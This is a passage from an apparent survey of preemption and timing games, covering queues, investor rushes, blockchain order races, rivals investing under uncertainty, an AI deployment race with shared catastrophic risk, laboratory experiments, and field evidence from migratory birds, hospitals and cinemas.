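For smaller groups with unpredictable service times, Juneja and Shimkin prove that the equilibrium is unique under a mild technical condition. Everyone uses the same distribution of arrival times, and no single moment has a positive probability. The arrival rate is constant before opening, drops suddenly at opening and then declines to zero. The drop occurs because a person who arrives after opening may find the counter idle. If it is idle, coming later saves no time in the queue and only makes the person later, so fewer rivals need to arrive in the meantime to make delay unattractive.

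With two people and an average service time of half an hour, each arrives between 34 minutes before opening and 37 minutes after it, and comes before opening three times in four. Their combined cost is 2.24. If someone could call the second person at the moment the counter became free, the combined cost would be 0.5. Unpredictable service times account for part of this gap, since the best fixed appointments, at opening and 33 minutes later, would still give a combined cost of 1.05.

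Juneja and Shimkin interpret the distribution of arrival times as what each person believes about the others, based on experience of similar queues or of the same cafeteria day after day. They don't expect people to pick their arrival times at random.

### Changing the penalty or the order of service

At a concert with unassigned seats, arrival time matters less than how many people have already sat down. Ravner's *Equilibrium Arrival Times to a Queue with Order Penalties* (2018) replaces the penalty for lateness with a penalty for each person who arrived earlier.

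In an example with two people, the average service time is half an hour, the queueing cost is 2 an hour and the penalty for coming second is 1. Each person arrives during the half hour before opening with probability one half, and every moment in that half hour is equally likely. After opening, anyone still absent arrives at a constant rate of once an hour, so there is no last possible arrival time. If there were one, a person arriving then would be sure to come second and might have to queue, but by coming much later would incur the same penalty and avoid the queue.

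Each person's expected cost is 1, the same as coming second without queueing. One of them has to come second, so 1 of their combined expected cost of 2 is unavoidable. The other 1 is time spent queueing, which equals the whole advantage of being first, as in the race for a single prize.

A ban on lining up before opening helps only in some cases. If the penalty for coming second is 3, the ban leads both people to arrive at opening, where chance decides who goes first, and each person's expected loss falls from 3 to 2. If the penalty is 0.5, each person arrives at opening with probability two thirds and otherwise stays away for at least 42 minutes, since the other person is probably still at the counter. Each person's expected loss stays at 0.5.

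Changing the order of service can remove the early rush. *Equilibrium arrivals to a last-come first-served preemptive-resume queue* (Breinbjerg, Platz and Østerdal, 2023) studies a queue where each new arrival goes straight to the front and interrupts whoever is at the counter. Nobody then gains by coming before opening, and in the only symmetric equilibrium people spread their arrivals over an interval that starts at opening. Earlier work by Platz and Østerdal found that, for a very large crowd, last-come first-served is the most efficient rule that keeps the counter busy and first-come first-served is the least. The 2023 paper shows by example that this ranking can reverse when there are only a few users.

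Choosing without seeing the others' choices causes losses even if nobody cares about being early. *Strategically Seeking Service* (Lariviere and Van Mieghem, 2003) studies people who only want to avoid a crowd. If ten people choose among ten time slots one after another and can see which slots are taken, each gets a slot alone. If they can't see, then in the only equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy, each person picks every slot with equal probability. On average, 3.5 slots stay empty, and each person has a 39% chance of being alone. With many people and many slots, the arrivals approach a Poisson process, the pattern of independent random arrivals that queueing theorists usually assume.

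### When the best place is neither first nor last

Park and Smith, who described the radio contest for the fifth caller, analyse blind timing games in which the payoff depends on a player's place in the order and waiting itself reduces the payoff. In equilibrium, periods of gradual movement alternate with sudden rushes.

The smallest example has three listeners and a prize for the second caller. The prize is worth 80, and waiting costs 1 a minute. In one equilibrium, each listener calls at a random moment during the first 30 minutes with probability one quarter, and all who haven't called by then call together at 30 minutes. The chance of being second is highest when each of the others has called with probability one half, which would happen after 40 minutes if the gradual phase continued. But if everyone still waiting rushed to call at that moment, each would have a one-in-three chance of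 being second, while a listener who called just before them would have a one-in-two chance. The rush therefore moves earlier and grows until joining it is as good as calling just before it. At 30 minutes, both give a 3/8 chance of winning the prize, which is worth 30 and just covers the cost of waiting.

In the other equilibrium, all three call immediately and each expects 26.7. Nobody gains by waiting, because a listener who let the other two call first would come third. More complicated prize schedules can have many equilibria, since wherever payoffs rise and then fall along the order, players may either arrive gradually or join a larger rush that skips the gradual phase.

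If the prizes go to the first and last of three players instead, each player moves immediately with probability three quarters. Those who wait move at times spread over the next 30 minutes, hoping to be last.

### Trickles and rushes in a large crowd

Waiting can also bring benefits. In *Greed, Fear, and Rushes* (Park and Smith, 2009), the payoff "ripens" until a harvest time and then "rots". *Rushes in Large Timing Games* (Anderson, Smith and Park, 2017) develops this idea for a crowd so large that no single player affects the others. Each player's payoff depends on the date and on the share of the crowd that has already moved.

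Players spread their moves over time only if all the dates they use are equally good overall. If later places in the order are worse, the date itself must be getting better to compensate, so a gradual race can happen only before harvest time. A gradual war of attrition, in which later places are better, can happen only after harvest time, when the date itself is getting worse.

If the best place is somewhere in the middle, places improve up to that point and get worse after it. The first part of the crowd could then move gradually only after harvest time, and the last part only before it. Both can't happen, because the first part moves before the last, so a rush must carry the crowd past the best place. Every equilibrium has exactly one rush.

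Anderson and colleagues define fear as the case where the first place is worth at least as much as the average place, and greed as the case where the last place is worth at least that much. Strict fear leads to an early rush, followed by a trickle of arrivals that ends at harvest time. Strict greed leads to a trickle that starts at harvest time and ends in a rush. Both patterns are equilibria when there is neither fear nor greed.

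Anderson and colleagues apply the theory to investors selling during a bubble. The price rises steadily from zero until the bubble bursts, and then the asset is worthless. The risk of a burst grows with the price and with each sale. Suppose that a lone investor would do best to sell at 100, and that the risk added by sales alone gives the last seller half the first seller's chance of getting out in time. But funds that sell later outperform their rivals and attract more money, so sellers also earn a bonus that grows with the share of investors who have already sold.

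| Bonus for the last seller | Pattern of sales |
|---|---|
| None | Gradual, from a price of 23 up to 100 |
| 100%, early equilibrium | Three quarters sell at once at 63, the rest gradually up to 100 |
| 100%, late equilibrium | One quarter sell gradually from 100 to 149, then the rest at once |
| 200% | Five eighths sell gradually from 100 to 224, then the rest at once |

Without a bonus, each investor expects 18.4, half of what a lone investor would expect. If they all sold at 100, each would get 27.6, but any one of them could get 36.8 by selling just before the others.

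With a bonus of 100%, selling together at 100 is also an equilibrium, and it pays 39.9, compared with 36.8 for the two patterns in the table. Anderson and colleagues consider it unsafe because an investor whose clock was slightly fast or slow would sell before or after the others and lose the difference. When a trickle of sales follows a rush, an investor can aim to sell just after the rush and lose almost nothing if the timing is slightly off.

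If the payoff is already high at the start, part of the crowd may move immediately, then nobody moves for a while, and then the rest move gradually. Anderson and colleagues call this alarm. In a panic, everyone moves at the start. These patterns remain equilibria even if players can watch each other, because in such a large crowd, one player deviating from the plan doesn't change what the others face.

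### Racing for a moment nobody can see

Traders on a blockchain, a shared ledger that adds transactions in batches, are uncertain about the opportunity as well as about each other. A large trade can move a price and leave a profit for whoever places the next order. Placing an order to capture that profit is called backrunning. On some blockchains, traders learn of the large trade too late to respond, so they send orders in the hope that one will land just after such a trade.

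*Timing Games* (Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) models this race. An opportunity appears at a random moment in a fixed window, and the first order after that moment wins it. Traders may send as many orders as they like, and each order costs the same whether or not it wins.

Suppose two traders compete for an opportunity worth 10, which is equally likely to appear at any moment in a one-second window, and each order costs 4. Neither trader sends an order in the first 0.4 seconds, because the opportunity is then less than 40% likely to have appeared. After that, the probability that a trader has sent an order by time x is ln(x/0.4), which reaches 92% at the end of the window, so 8% of the time the trader sends nothing.

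An order sent at 0.4 seconds wins if the opportunity has already appeared, which has a 40% chance. An order sent at the end of the window certainly comes after the opportunity, but there is a 60% chance that the rival has already taken it. Every order sent between these two times also has a 40% chance of winning, so it earns 4 on average, which equals its cost.

On average, the traders together send 1.83 orders and spend 7.3. They capture the opportunity 73% of the time and earn an average of 7.3, so their expected profit is zero. In the model, an opportunity that neither trader captures goes to someone else, such as the operator who assembles the next batch of transactions.

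If orders are cheap, each trader sends several. Only the time of the first is random, and a fixed rule then determines the times of the others. A trader never sends two orders very close together, because the second would add too little to the chance of winning to cover its cost. So in equilibrium, traders don't send orders at a constant random rate, which would sometimes put two close together.

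Mazorra and colleagues prove that there is only one symmetric equilibrium and that it gives every trader zero expected profit, regardless of the number of traders or when the opportunity is most likely to appear. The expected total number of orders is always less than the value of the opportunity divided by the cost of an order, but by less than one. If an order costs 0.5 and the opportunity is worth 10, the traders send between 19 and 20 orders on average and spend at least 9.5 on them, although a single order at the end of the window would capture the opportunity. Most of the orders fail. Much of the spending may be revenue for whoever collects the fees, but the extra orders also take up capacity and can delay other users.

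In the numerical solutions, the total number of orders falls slightly as the number of traders grows, approaching the lower bound of 19 in this example. The game also has asymmetric equilibria, including some in which certain traders stay inactive for part of the window. Mazorra and colleagues expect profits to be zero in those as well, but have proved it only for the symmetric equilibrium.

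## Uncertain prizes and hidden rivals

Traders who race to capture a blockchain opportunity don't know when it will appear. In other races the players can see the prize but don't know what it will be worth later. Suppose a claimant can pay 100 at any time to take a prize of value V. The value grows by 2% a year on average, with a volatility of 0.2, so in a typical year it ends up about 20% above or below the trend. The discount rate is 8%.

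### How long a lone claimant waits

A claimant with no rivals chooses a threshold, V*, and takes the prize when its value first reaches V*. The claimant then receives V* − 100, but at an unknown date, so we need the average discount for the wait.

Let μ be the growth rate, σ the volatility and r the discount rate. If V is raised to a power b, the result grows on average at a rate of μb + ½σ²b(b − 1) a year. The second term is there because fluctuations raise the average of an upward-curving function. We choose b so that this growth exactly offsets discounting:

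½σ²b(b − 1) + μb − r = 0.

The discounted value of V^b then stays constant on average, so a payment of 1 when V reaches V* is worth (V/V*)^b today. Here b must be the positive root of the equation, because with the negative root V^b would grow without limit as V fell towards zero.

If I is the cost, the claimant maximises (V/V*)^b × (V* − I). Raising the threshold by 1% increases the eventual gain by V*/(V* − I) percent and reduces the discount factor by b percent. At the best threshold these are equal, which gives

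V* = I × b/(b − 1).

With the numbers above, the equation reduces to 0.02b² = 0.08, so b is 2 and the claimant waits until the prize is worth 200, twice its cost. At a value of 150, claiming immediately gains 50, while waiting for 200 is worth (150/200)² × 100 = 56.25. Waiting is better partly because the value may fall, in which case the claimant will not have spent the 100.

### What a rival changes

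When two identical players want the prize and only one can have it, the leader gets L = V − 100 and the follower gets F = 0. These payoffs are equal when V is 100, so one player takes the prize as soon as its value covers its cost. At that moment, a lone claimant would have expected to gain (100/200)² × 100 = 25 from waiting, but competition reduces this gain to zero.

The race is less severe if the second player can enter later. Suppose V is the value of having a market to oneself forever, and each firm gets 40% of it once both are in. The follower enters when its share is worth 200, which happens when V reaches 500. The formulas in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* then give

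L = V − 100 − 300(V/500)² and F = 100(V/500)².

The 300 is the leader's loss when its rival arrives. L first equals F at a value of 125, where both are 6.25. The threshold of 125 corresponds to the preemption date in the deterministic case. The next table gives the results for other volatilities.

| Volatility | b | Lone claimant | Two rivals, one prize | Two rivals, second can enter later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
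| 0 | 4 | 133 | 100 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 200 | 100 | 125 |
| 0.4 | 1.44 | 326 | 100 | 183 |

Greater uncertainty makes a lone claimant wait longer, but it has no effect on a race in which the loser gets nothing. If the loser can enter later, greater uncertainty does delay the race, because it makes the right to wait and see worth more.

### Where deterministic intuitions fail

A curve of L against the value of the prize doesn't show whether a leader gains by waiting, as a curve of L against time does in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. The lone claimant's gain, V − 100, always rises with V, yet when V is 250 it is better to take 150 immediately than to wait for V to reach 300. V may take years to reach 300 or may fall first, so the prospect of gaining 200 then is worth only (250/300)² × 200 = 139 now.

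Several applied papers also assumed that a firm should wait whenever following currently pays more than leading. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* proves that this is correct in its model, where it holds because one firm's investment never increases the other's revenue. A firm can therefore plan to invest on the date it would choose as a follower, and it loses nothing on average if its rival invests before then.

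Uncertainty makes the largest difference when demand can fall. In a growing market without uncertainty, demand rises towards the level at which both firms would race, and a firm that finds demand already above that level need not fear a race. With uncertainty, demand may fall back to that level.

*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* considers a case in which two firms already earn money from an old product, and investing costs firm B 25% more than firm A. Both invest if demand reaches 150. A race to invest first could start when demand is around 100, but at somewhat higher levels B doesn't want to lead because A would follow too soon.

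Suppose demand is now 115. Without the threat of a race, A would wait for demand to reach 150, and if demand fell instead, it could keep its old product. With the threat, A would have to invest if demand fell to 100, where its extra revenue of 70 a year wouldn't cover the interest of 80 on its investment. Waiting no longer protects A from this bad outcome, so it invests when demand reaches 122 rather than 150.

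### Secret progress

In these races, each player knows what its rival has and can do. Without this knowledge, a player can't tell how dangerous it is to wait, and in three well-known models players act later as a result.

*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies two firms developing competing inventions. Each invention gains value in jumps of random size at random times, and only its owner sees these jumps. Continuing the research costs money. The first firm to patent ends the race and gets a payoff that depends on how good its invention is, while the other gets less.

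In equilibrium, each firm patents once the value of its invention exceeds a threshold that falls over time. As the race goes on, the rival has had more time to make progress, so each firm becomes more afraid of losing and settles for a less valuable invention.

All a firm knows about its rival is that the rival hasn't patented yet. This tells the firm only that the rival's invention is worth less than the current threshold, because inventions never lose value and the threshold never rises, so a rival below today's threshold was also below every earlier one. Suppose the usual pace of research implies a 60% chance that the rival's invention is worth less than 5 and an 80% chance that it is worth less than the current threshold of 8. Since the rival hasn't patented, the chance that its invention is worth less than 5 is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

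If progress were public, a firm that saw its rival approaching the threshold would patent first. The rival would foresee this and patent at a still lower value, and the threshold would keep falling. Secrecy limits this fall because neither firm knows whether the other is close. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that, under some regularity conditions, the race lasts longer on average than it would with public information. If each firm's payoff depends only on its own invention, the race is still shorter than the firms would choose if they shared their payoffs.

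Stronger patents can also delay disclosure. They make the current invention more valuable, but they increase the reward for waiting until it improves. The second effect is larger when research is expensive enough compared with developing the result.

### Rivals who may not exist

A scientist with a new idea may not know whether anyone else has had it. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) models this situation with two players, each of whom gets an idea at a secret random time and can't act before then. The first to act takes the whole prize and ends the game, so a player can only learn that a rival exists by losing to it.

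As an example, take a market that has room for one firm and earns it 10 a year. The entry cost, valued at date 0, is 150e^(−0.2t), so

L(t) = 100e^(−0.1t) − 150e^(−0.2t).

Entry first breaks even at year 4.05, and L reaches its peak of 16.7 at year 10.99. If both players were known to have the idea from the start, one would enter at year 4.05 and gain nothing. A player certain it had no rival would wait until year 10.99.

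When a rival may or may not exist, a player that had the idea early is indifferent between all entry dates in some interval. Entering later raises its payoff from winning, L(t), but also the chance that a rival has entered first. These effects cancel if L(t) multiplied by the probability that the rival hasn't entered yet stays constant. The interval ends when the percentage growth rate of L no longer exceeds the rate at which new rivals appear. After that, a player enters as soon as it has the idea.

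The next table shows how the result depends on how quickly ideas come. It lists the payoff to a player that has the idea before the interval begins.

| Average time until a player has the idea | Interval of entry dates | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 7.4 to 10.1 | 13.5 |
| 10 years | 5.2 to 8.1 | 6.6 |
| 1 year | 4.06 to 4.9 | 0.04 |

As Bobtcheff and Mariotti point out, the model connects two older ones. When ideas are rare, a player behaves almost like the leader in Reinganum's model, who can commit to its best date. When ideas arrive quickly, the outcome approaches that of Fudenberg and Tirole's model, in which the race eliminates the whole gain.

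The danger of losing is greatest at the beginning of the interval. With an average of ten years, a rival that hasn't yet entered does so at a rate of 70% a year at year 5.2, but only 10% a year at year 8.1. If ideas then come at an increasing rate, entry speeds up again. Bobtcheff and Mariotti therefore predict that patenting will be frequent at first, then less frequent, then frequent again.

### Doubts about what a rival can do

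In Hendricks's model, both firms exist from the start, but each may be an innovator, which can adopt a technology first, or an imitator, which can only copy. Each firm knows only its own type.

If there is even a tiny doubt about whether a rival is an imitator, innovators cannot always enter on the preemption date in equilibrium. If they did, a firm that saw no entry on that date would conclude that its rival was an imitator and would wait for its own best date. An innovator would then gain by staying out and letting its rival draw the wrong conclusion. In equilibrium, innovators all wait for a while and then enter at random times, up to the leader's best date, and a firm looks more like an imitator the longer it stays out.

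How much the doubt helps depends on the payoffs. In the new market, where following is worth 4 and leading on the best date is worth 13, Hendricks's equations imply that innovators wait until leading is worth 4 + 9q, where q is the probability that a firm is an imitator. If q is 10%, entry can begin at year 2.43 instead of 2.23, and an innovator expects a payoff of 4.9 instead of 4. If a firm waits until year 4, there is an 85% chance that its rival has already entered.

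The delay is longer if the follower's payoff also rises with time. Suppose both payoffs rise in a straight line from the preemption date, and F rises 80% as fast as L. If q is only 1%, the firms wait for 40% of the time between the preemption date and the leader's best date. The leader then earns more than the follower, so rent equalization fails. As q approaches zero, the usual preemption outcome returns.

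A firm's type never changes in this model, so a rival's inaction is more reassuring than in Bobtcheff and Mariotti's model, where new players can have the idea at any time and a rival that was absent last year may be present now. Secret costs can create a similar doubt, and experimenters have tested a race with secret costs in the laboratory.

### Learning less in order to be first

Players who need time to find out whether the prize is worth having may act before they know, so hidden information doesn't always make them more patient.

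*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two players who can each take a risky action, such as starting mass production of a new car, or a safe one with zero payoff. The risky action is profitable only if the technology works. Before deciding, a player can pay for research that may produce conclusive good or bad news. Bad news would come faster than good, so a player who has heard nothing grows more confident that the technology works. Neither player sees the other's results or actions, but the first to take the risky action earns more.

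A lone player would research until its confidence reached a fixed level. With a rival, a player that begins with moderate doubts researches for a while, then stops at a random moment and takes the risky action. If both players are fairly optimistic at the start, there is an equilibrium in which neither does research and each immediately chooses at random between the risky and the safe action.

Bai finds that this can happen even if research is free, because it still takes time. Suppose the technology has an 80% chance of working. The first player to produce gains 10 if it works and loses 10 if it doesn't. Producing at the same time as the rival lowers a player's payoff by 10, and producing second lowers it by 20.

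In equilibrium, each player produces immediately with probability 0.6. Producing immediately has an expected payoff of 8 − 2 − 0.6 × 10 = 0, the same as the safe action. A player that waited for good news would still face a 60% chance of being second, so producing would have an expected payoff of 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2 even if the technology worked, which is worse than the safe action. A lone player could do the research first, produce only if the technology worked, and expect a payoff of 8.

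This effect may reverse depending on what players can observe. Bai describes a related model by Bobtcheff and coauthors in which investment is public but a player may quit without the other noticing. If nobody has invested yet, the rival may have quit after getting bad news. A player that fears this does more research before investing.

### Losses that fall on both players

So far, moving early has harmed only the player that moves, which lowers L but not F. Haste can also endanger everyone, and this affects the race differently.

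Suppose the first player to act gives up 1 for an 80% chance of gaining 10. The other 20% of the time, there is a disaster and each player loses D, whoever acted.

| Loss to each player in a disaster, D | Leader, L | Follower, F | L − F | Each player if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | −4 | 7 | 0 |
| 100 | −13 | −20 | 7 | 0 |

The expected loss, 0.2D, appears in both L and F, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A fine that only the leader pays after a disaster would not cancel, and a fine of 35 would make L equal F.

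But the shared loss does not cancel when a player compares acting first with nobody acting. When D is 100, a player that is sure its rival is about to act prefers to act first and get −13 instead of −20, but if it is sure its rival will hold back, it prefers to wait and get 0. A large shared loss can therefore make a player's choice depend on whether it trusts its rival to wait.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race between two identical players to deploy an AI system that outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. The first to deploy takes almost the whole prize, but if the system proves unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophic loss. Because this loss cancels out of L − F, the difference between the leader's and the follower's payoffs, Tan concludes that a larger loss doesn't deter deployment, and that players may deploy even when they expect to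 end up worse off. If a player thinks its rival is less careful, a larger potential loss gives it more reason to go first. Tan proposes making the first to deploy liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. The main objection is that the model compares leading only with following. If both players held back, neither would suffer the loss, so the conclusion depends on each expecting the other to deploy. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way.

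In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms advance a technology until each stops for good. Disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can strike only while at least one firm is advancing the frontier. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a ceiling. Beyond a certain point, a firm would stop if its rival did, so either firm can end the race by stopping first. Greater risk lowers this ceiling. If firms learn of a stop only after a long delay, racing until disaster strikes is also an equilibrium. In a version where a rival may be a type that never stops, it is the only equilibrium when firms trust each other too little. The main objection is that the ceiling requires stopping to be permanent and to end the danger. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that it no longer applies if firms can start again. They also find that if the danger persists after both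 firms stop, a uniformly higher risk prolongs the race, because the firms have less future profit to protect.

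## What experiments and field data show

A player may move early to beat a rival or because the early date suits it anyway. Experimenters can tell these explanations apart by giving people the same opportunity with and without rivals.

### A race with secret costs

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, ran such a test with 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. (This is a different Anderson from the one who modelled rushes in large crowds.) Each student watched the value of an investment, which started at 50, rose or fell by 3% five times a second with a slight upward trend, and could vanish at any moment. Each student also had a secret cost, picked at random between 50 and 80. The students competed in groups of three that changed every round. The first in a group to invest received the value minus their own cost, and the others got nothing. There were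 25 of these rounds, which made 600 groups. The students also played ten rounds alone before the group rounds and ten after.

A student playing alone faced the same problem as the lone claimant waiting for a prize to grow. The best threshold for investing was about 1.5 times the cost in half of the sessions and 1.8 times in the other half, where the opportunity tended to last longer. In a race, the equilibrium threshold for a player with cost C is slightly below (2C + 80)/3. The table compares these thresholds, for a mid-range cost of 65, with the median value at which students of all costs invested.

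| Situation | Best or equilibrium threshold at a cost of 65 | Observed median |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, short-lived opportunity | 97.5 | About 80 |
| Alone, longer-lived opportunity | 117 | About 87 |
| In a group of three, either kind | Just below 70 | 66 to 67 |

As predicted, students invested much sooner when they had rivals, and with rivals the kind of opportunity made no detectable difference. They departed further from theory when they played alone, investing too soon.

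The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the races, and the one with the highest cost won fewer than 5%. When the student with the middle cost beat the one with the lowest, their costs typically differed by only 2.5, compared with an average gap of 7.5.

In equilibrium, players with higher costs also accept a smaller markup over cost, but the students' markups showed no clear relation to their costs. The predicted pattern appears only when the analysis gives more weight to players with more at stake. A student with a cost above 65 could expect to earn less than 7.5 cents a round, so had little reason to choose carefully. In the version published in 2010, Anderson and colleagues call the support for this prediction "more qualified".

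In simulations, a player who used the best fixed markup instead of the equilibrium strategy lost less than one cent a round. The students began close to that markup but then lowered theirs by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round, so with practice they moved somewhat too early.

### Selling before the others

Brunnermeier and Morgan studied a race in which players learn at different times that it has begun (*Clock Games*, 2008). In 16 sessions at the University of California, Berkeley, 192 students traded in groups of six. The price of an asset rose by 2% every half second. The true value rose with the price at first, but in each half-second period there was a 1% chance that it would stop rising. After it stopped, each trader received a message, with a random delay of up to 90 periods, that the price had passed the true value. The first three to sell got the current price, and the other three got the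 lower true value.

In equilibrium, each trader waits a fixed time after the message and then sells. Waiting is safer when messages are spread over a longer window, because a trader then knows less about when the others received theirs. Brunnermeier and Morgan therefore shortened the window to 50 periods in some sessions. In others they kept it at 90 but let traders see each sale. Everyone else should then sell immediately after the first one. The table gives predicted and observed averages over the last 25 of 45 rounds, measured in half-second periods.

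| Measure | Window of 90 | Window of 50 | Window of 90, visible sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the value's last rise to the third sale | 62 predicted, 43 observed | 26 predicted, 26 observed | 28 predicted, 32 observed |
| First seller's wait after the message | 23 predicted, 7 observed | 5 predicted, 4 observed | 14 predicted, 7 observed |
| Gap between first and second sale | 13 predicted, 23 observed | 7 predicted, 19 observed | 1 predicted, 4 observed |
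| Gap between second and third sale | 13 predicted, 15 observed | 7 predicted, 9 observed | 1 predicted, 2 observed |

The observed waits understate how long traders intended to wait, because the most patient traders had often not sold when the round ended. A statistical correction raises the average wait to 17 periods with the long window and 11 with the short one. Traders therefore sold sooner than predicted with the long window and later than predicted with the short one. Lengthening the window made them wait about 6 periods longer, instead of the predicted 18.

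Visible sales produced the predicted rush after the first sale, though a slightly slower one. They did not shorten the first seller's wait.

Some traders sold before receiving any message. In more than 10% of rounds with the long window, three of them sold while the true value was still rising, which should never happen in equilibrium. Traders were also more likely to sell early, and waited less after the message, if the value had been rising for a long time, although the length of the rise should make no difference in equilibrium. Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that some traders sold once the price reached a level that satisfied them.

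### Can a quick reply stop the race?

In theory, two firms can safely postpone joint entry if each can respond to the other instantly, but even a slight delay in responding can make waiting unsafe. *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty* (Calford and Oprea, 2017) uses a laboratory game to test whether people behave differently in the two cases.

Calford's doctoral thesis (2016) describes in full an experiment in which 274 students at the University of British Columbia chose when to enter a market, in pairs that changed every round. The two players did best jointly if both entered 40% of the way through the round, but each could gain by entering a little before the other.

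In one version of Calford and Oprea's experiment, each 60-second round was divided into four-second steps, and students saw a rival's entry only when the step ended. In another, they could enter at any moment, and the clock stopped for five seconds after the first entry so that the rival could reply without losing game time. In three more versions, the clock kept running, so the students' reaction time of about half a second delayed the reply. These three versions had rounds of 10, 60 or 280 seconds, to vary how much the delay mattered.

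| Version | Delay in replying, as a share of the round | Equilibrium entry | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-second steps | One step, 7% | At once | At once |
| 10 seconds | 5% | At once | 2% of the way |
| 60 seconds | 0.8% | At once | 19% |
| 280 seconds | 0.2% | At once | 33% |
| Clock stops | None | Any date up to 40% | 39% |

When time advanced in steps, nearly everyone entered immediately. With a stopped clock, nearly everyone waited until the jointly best date, although earlier entry was also an equilibrium. In the 60-second and 280-second rounds with natural reactions, students waited much longer than exact equilibrium allows.

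Approximate equilibrium allows this waiting, because preempting a rival who responds in half a second gains very little in a long round. But it allows any entry date up to 40%, so it doesn't explain why the median rose steadily as the delay became less important.

Calford obtains a sharper prediction by comparing entering now with waiting until the 40% mark but replying at once if the rival enters first. Waiting is the better plan only if the player is confident enough that the rival will wait too, and one can calculate the required confidence at each moment. It passes one half at the start of a 10-second round, 20% of the way through a 60-second round and 31% of the way through a 280-second round. The median entry times lie within about two percentage points of these points in the round.

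A rule that minimises the largest possible regret also fits the results well. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by making the best reply to the rival's plan. Calford and Oprea chose these explanations after seeing the main results, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. But the regret rule also fitted two further versions of the experiment with a smaller reward for going first, and earlier experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players can cooperate or exploit each other.

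### Do stronger birds arrive first?

Nobody can assign migratory birds to travel with or without rivals, so field studies have mostly tested whether birds that arrive early are stronger. Kokko cited evidence in 1999 that early males sang more in willow warblers, blackcaps and pied flycatchers, and that older males often arrived before yearlings.

Later studies mostly agree. *Spatial Isolation and Temporal Variation in Fitness and Condition Facilitate Divergence* compares 45 blackcaps that had returned to a study site for at least a second year with 759 others. The returning birds arrived on day 11 on average, and the others on day 17. Birds that arrived earlier also tended to be in better condition, but the relation was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.22. If we picked two birds at random, the earlier one would be in better condition about 61% of the time.

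*Timing of arrival from spring migration is associated with flight performance* reports a link between arrival date and flying ability in barn swallows. Mitrus (2017) found that older male red-breasted flycatchers arrived in a Polish forest before younger ones (*Early arriving males wait longer for a mate than later arrivals*).

Birds that migrate early also tend to breed more successfully. *Individuals departing non-breeding areas early achieve earlier breeding and higher breeding success* tracked pied flycatchers with small devices that record location. Across 56 journeys, leaving Africa a day earlier was associated with arriving about a third of a day earlier, and males arrived eight days before females. But researchers normally have to recapture a bird to read its device, so a bird that arrived too early and died would be missing from the data. Such studies can therefore make early arrival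 look safer than it is.

The Danish ringing records avoid this problem because they come from birds that people found dead. Kokko also cites direct evidence from barn swallows that early arrival raises mortality less in high-quality males, as the model assumes.

Arriving early can also have milder drawbacks. Mitrus found that early male flycatchers waited longer for a mate than late ones. The wait didn't depend on a male's age or body measurements, so older males waited no less than younger ones that arrived on the same date.

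### Does crowding advance arrival?

Crowding would be a better test of the race, but the evidence on it is thinner. *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* followed red-backed shrikes over three breeding seasons. Males settled earlier where other males had already settled nearby, but the statistical support for this effect was weak. Even a clear effect would be hard to interpret, because a good site attracts both early arrivals and neighbours.

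Young great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, compete for territories in spring. *Selection for territory acquisition is modulated by social network structure* covers three winters, with 520, 152 and 411 young birds. The factors that helped a bird get a territory had less clear effects in the winter with few competitors. This fits the idea that a good start matters most when space is short.

However, the same study offers little sign that crowding changed arrival dates. Differences between years explained only 2.7% of the variation in when birds arrived, while differences between broods explained 12%. If birds had responded strongly to the number of rivals, we would expect arrival dates to vary more from year to year.

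### Hospitals, cinemas and protein structures

Economists have tried to measure preemption by estimating firms' profits and costs from their entry dates, then calculating what the firms would have done without a reason to preempt.

Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, studied when American hospitals bought magnetic resonance imaging scanners. Competition gives hospitals a reason to preempt each other, and it also lowers what a hospital earns from its scanner once rivals have scanners too. Economists call this loss business stealing, and it would matter even if every hospital fixed its adoption date in advance. Schmidt-Dengler found that competition changed adoption dates and payoffs substantially, but mostly through business stealing rather than preemption.

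Adoption dates also depend on how hospitals are paid. *Managed Care and Technology Adoption in Health Care* found that scanners spread more slowly between 1983 and 1993 in areas where health maintenance organisations (insurers that limit spending on care) had a larger market share. Researchers who ignore such differences could attribute early adoption to a race between hospitals when the cause was generous payment.

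Preemption had a larger measured effect on American drive-in cinemas opened between 1945 and 1957. *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* predicts that preemption matters most in markets of intermediate size, where an early entrant may change whether a rival enters at all. A town with room for only one cinema is unlikely to attract a second anyway, and in a large city rivals will come whatever the first firm does. Early entry followed the predicted pattern.

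The estimated model implies that preemption increased early entry by up to 40%. An earlier version of the study estimated an increase of up to 50% in mid-size markets, with no change in the long-run number of cinemas. On average, firms paid 5% more to enter and lost 1% of their expected value. Preemption therefore affected entry dates much more than firms' value, whereas in the simplest races firms compete away the whole advantage of being first.

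Biologists also race to publish the structures of proteins, which they deposit in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with standard measures of quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that structures of greater scientific promise attracted more competitors, and that teams finished them faster but at lower quality. In *Scooped!* (2025), they found that teams whose rivals published first were 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, and that they received 20% fewer citations. The loser therefore keeps much of the prize, as a bird does when the second-best territory is nearly as good as the best.

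### Telling a race from a head start

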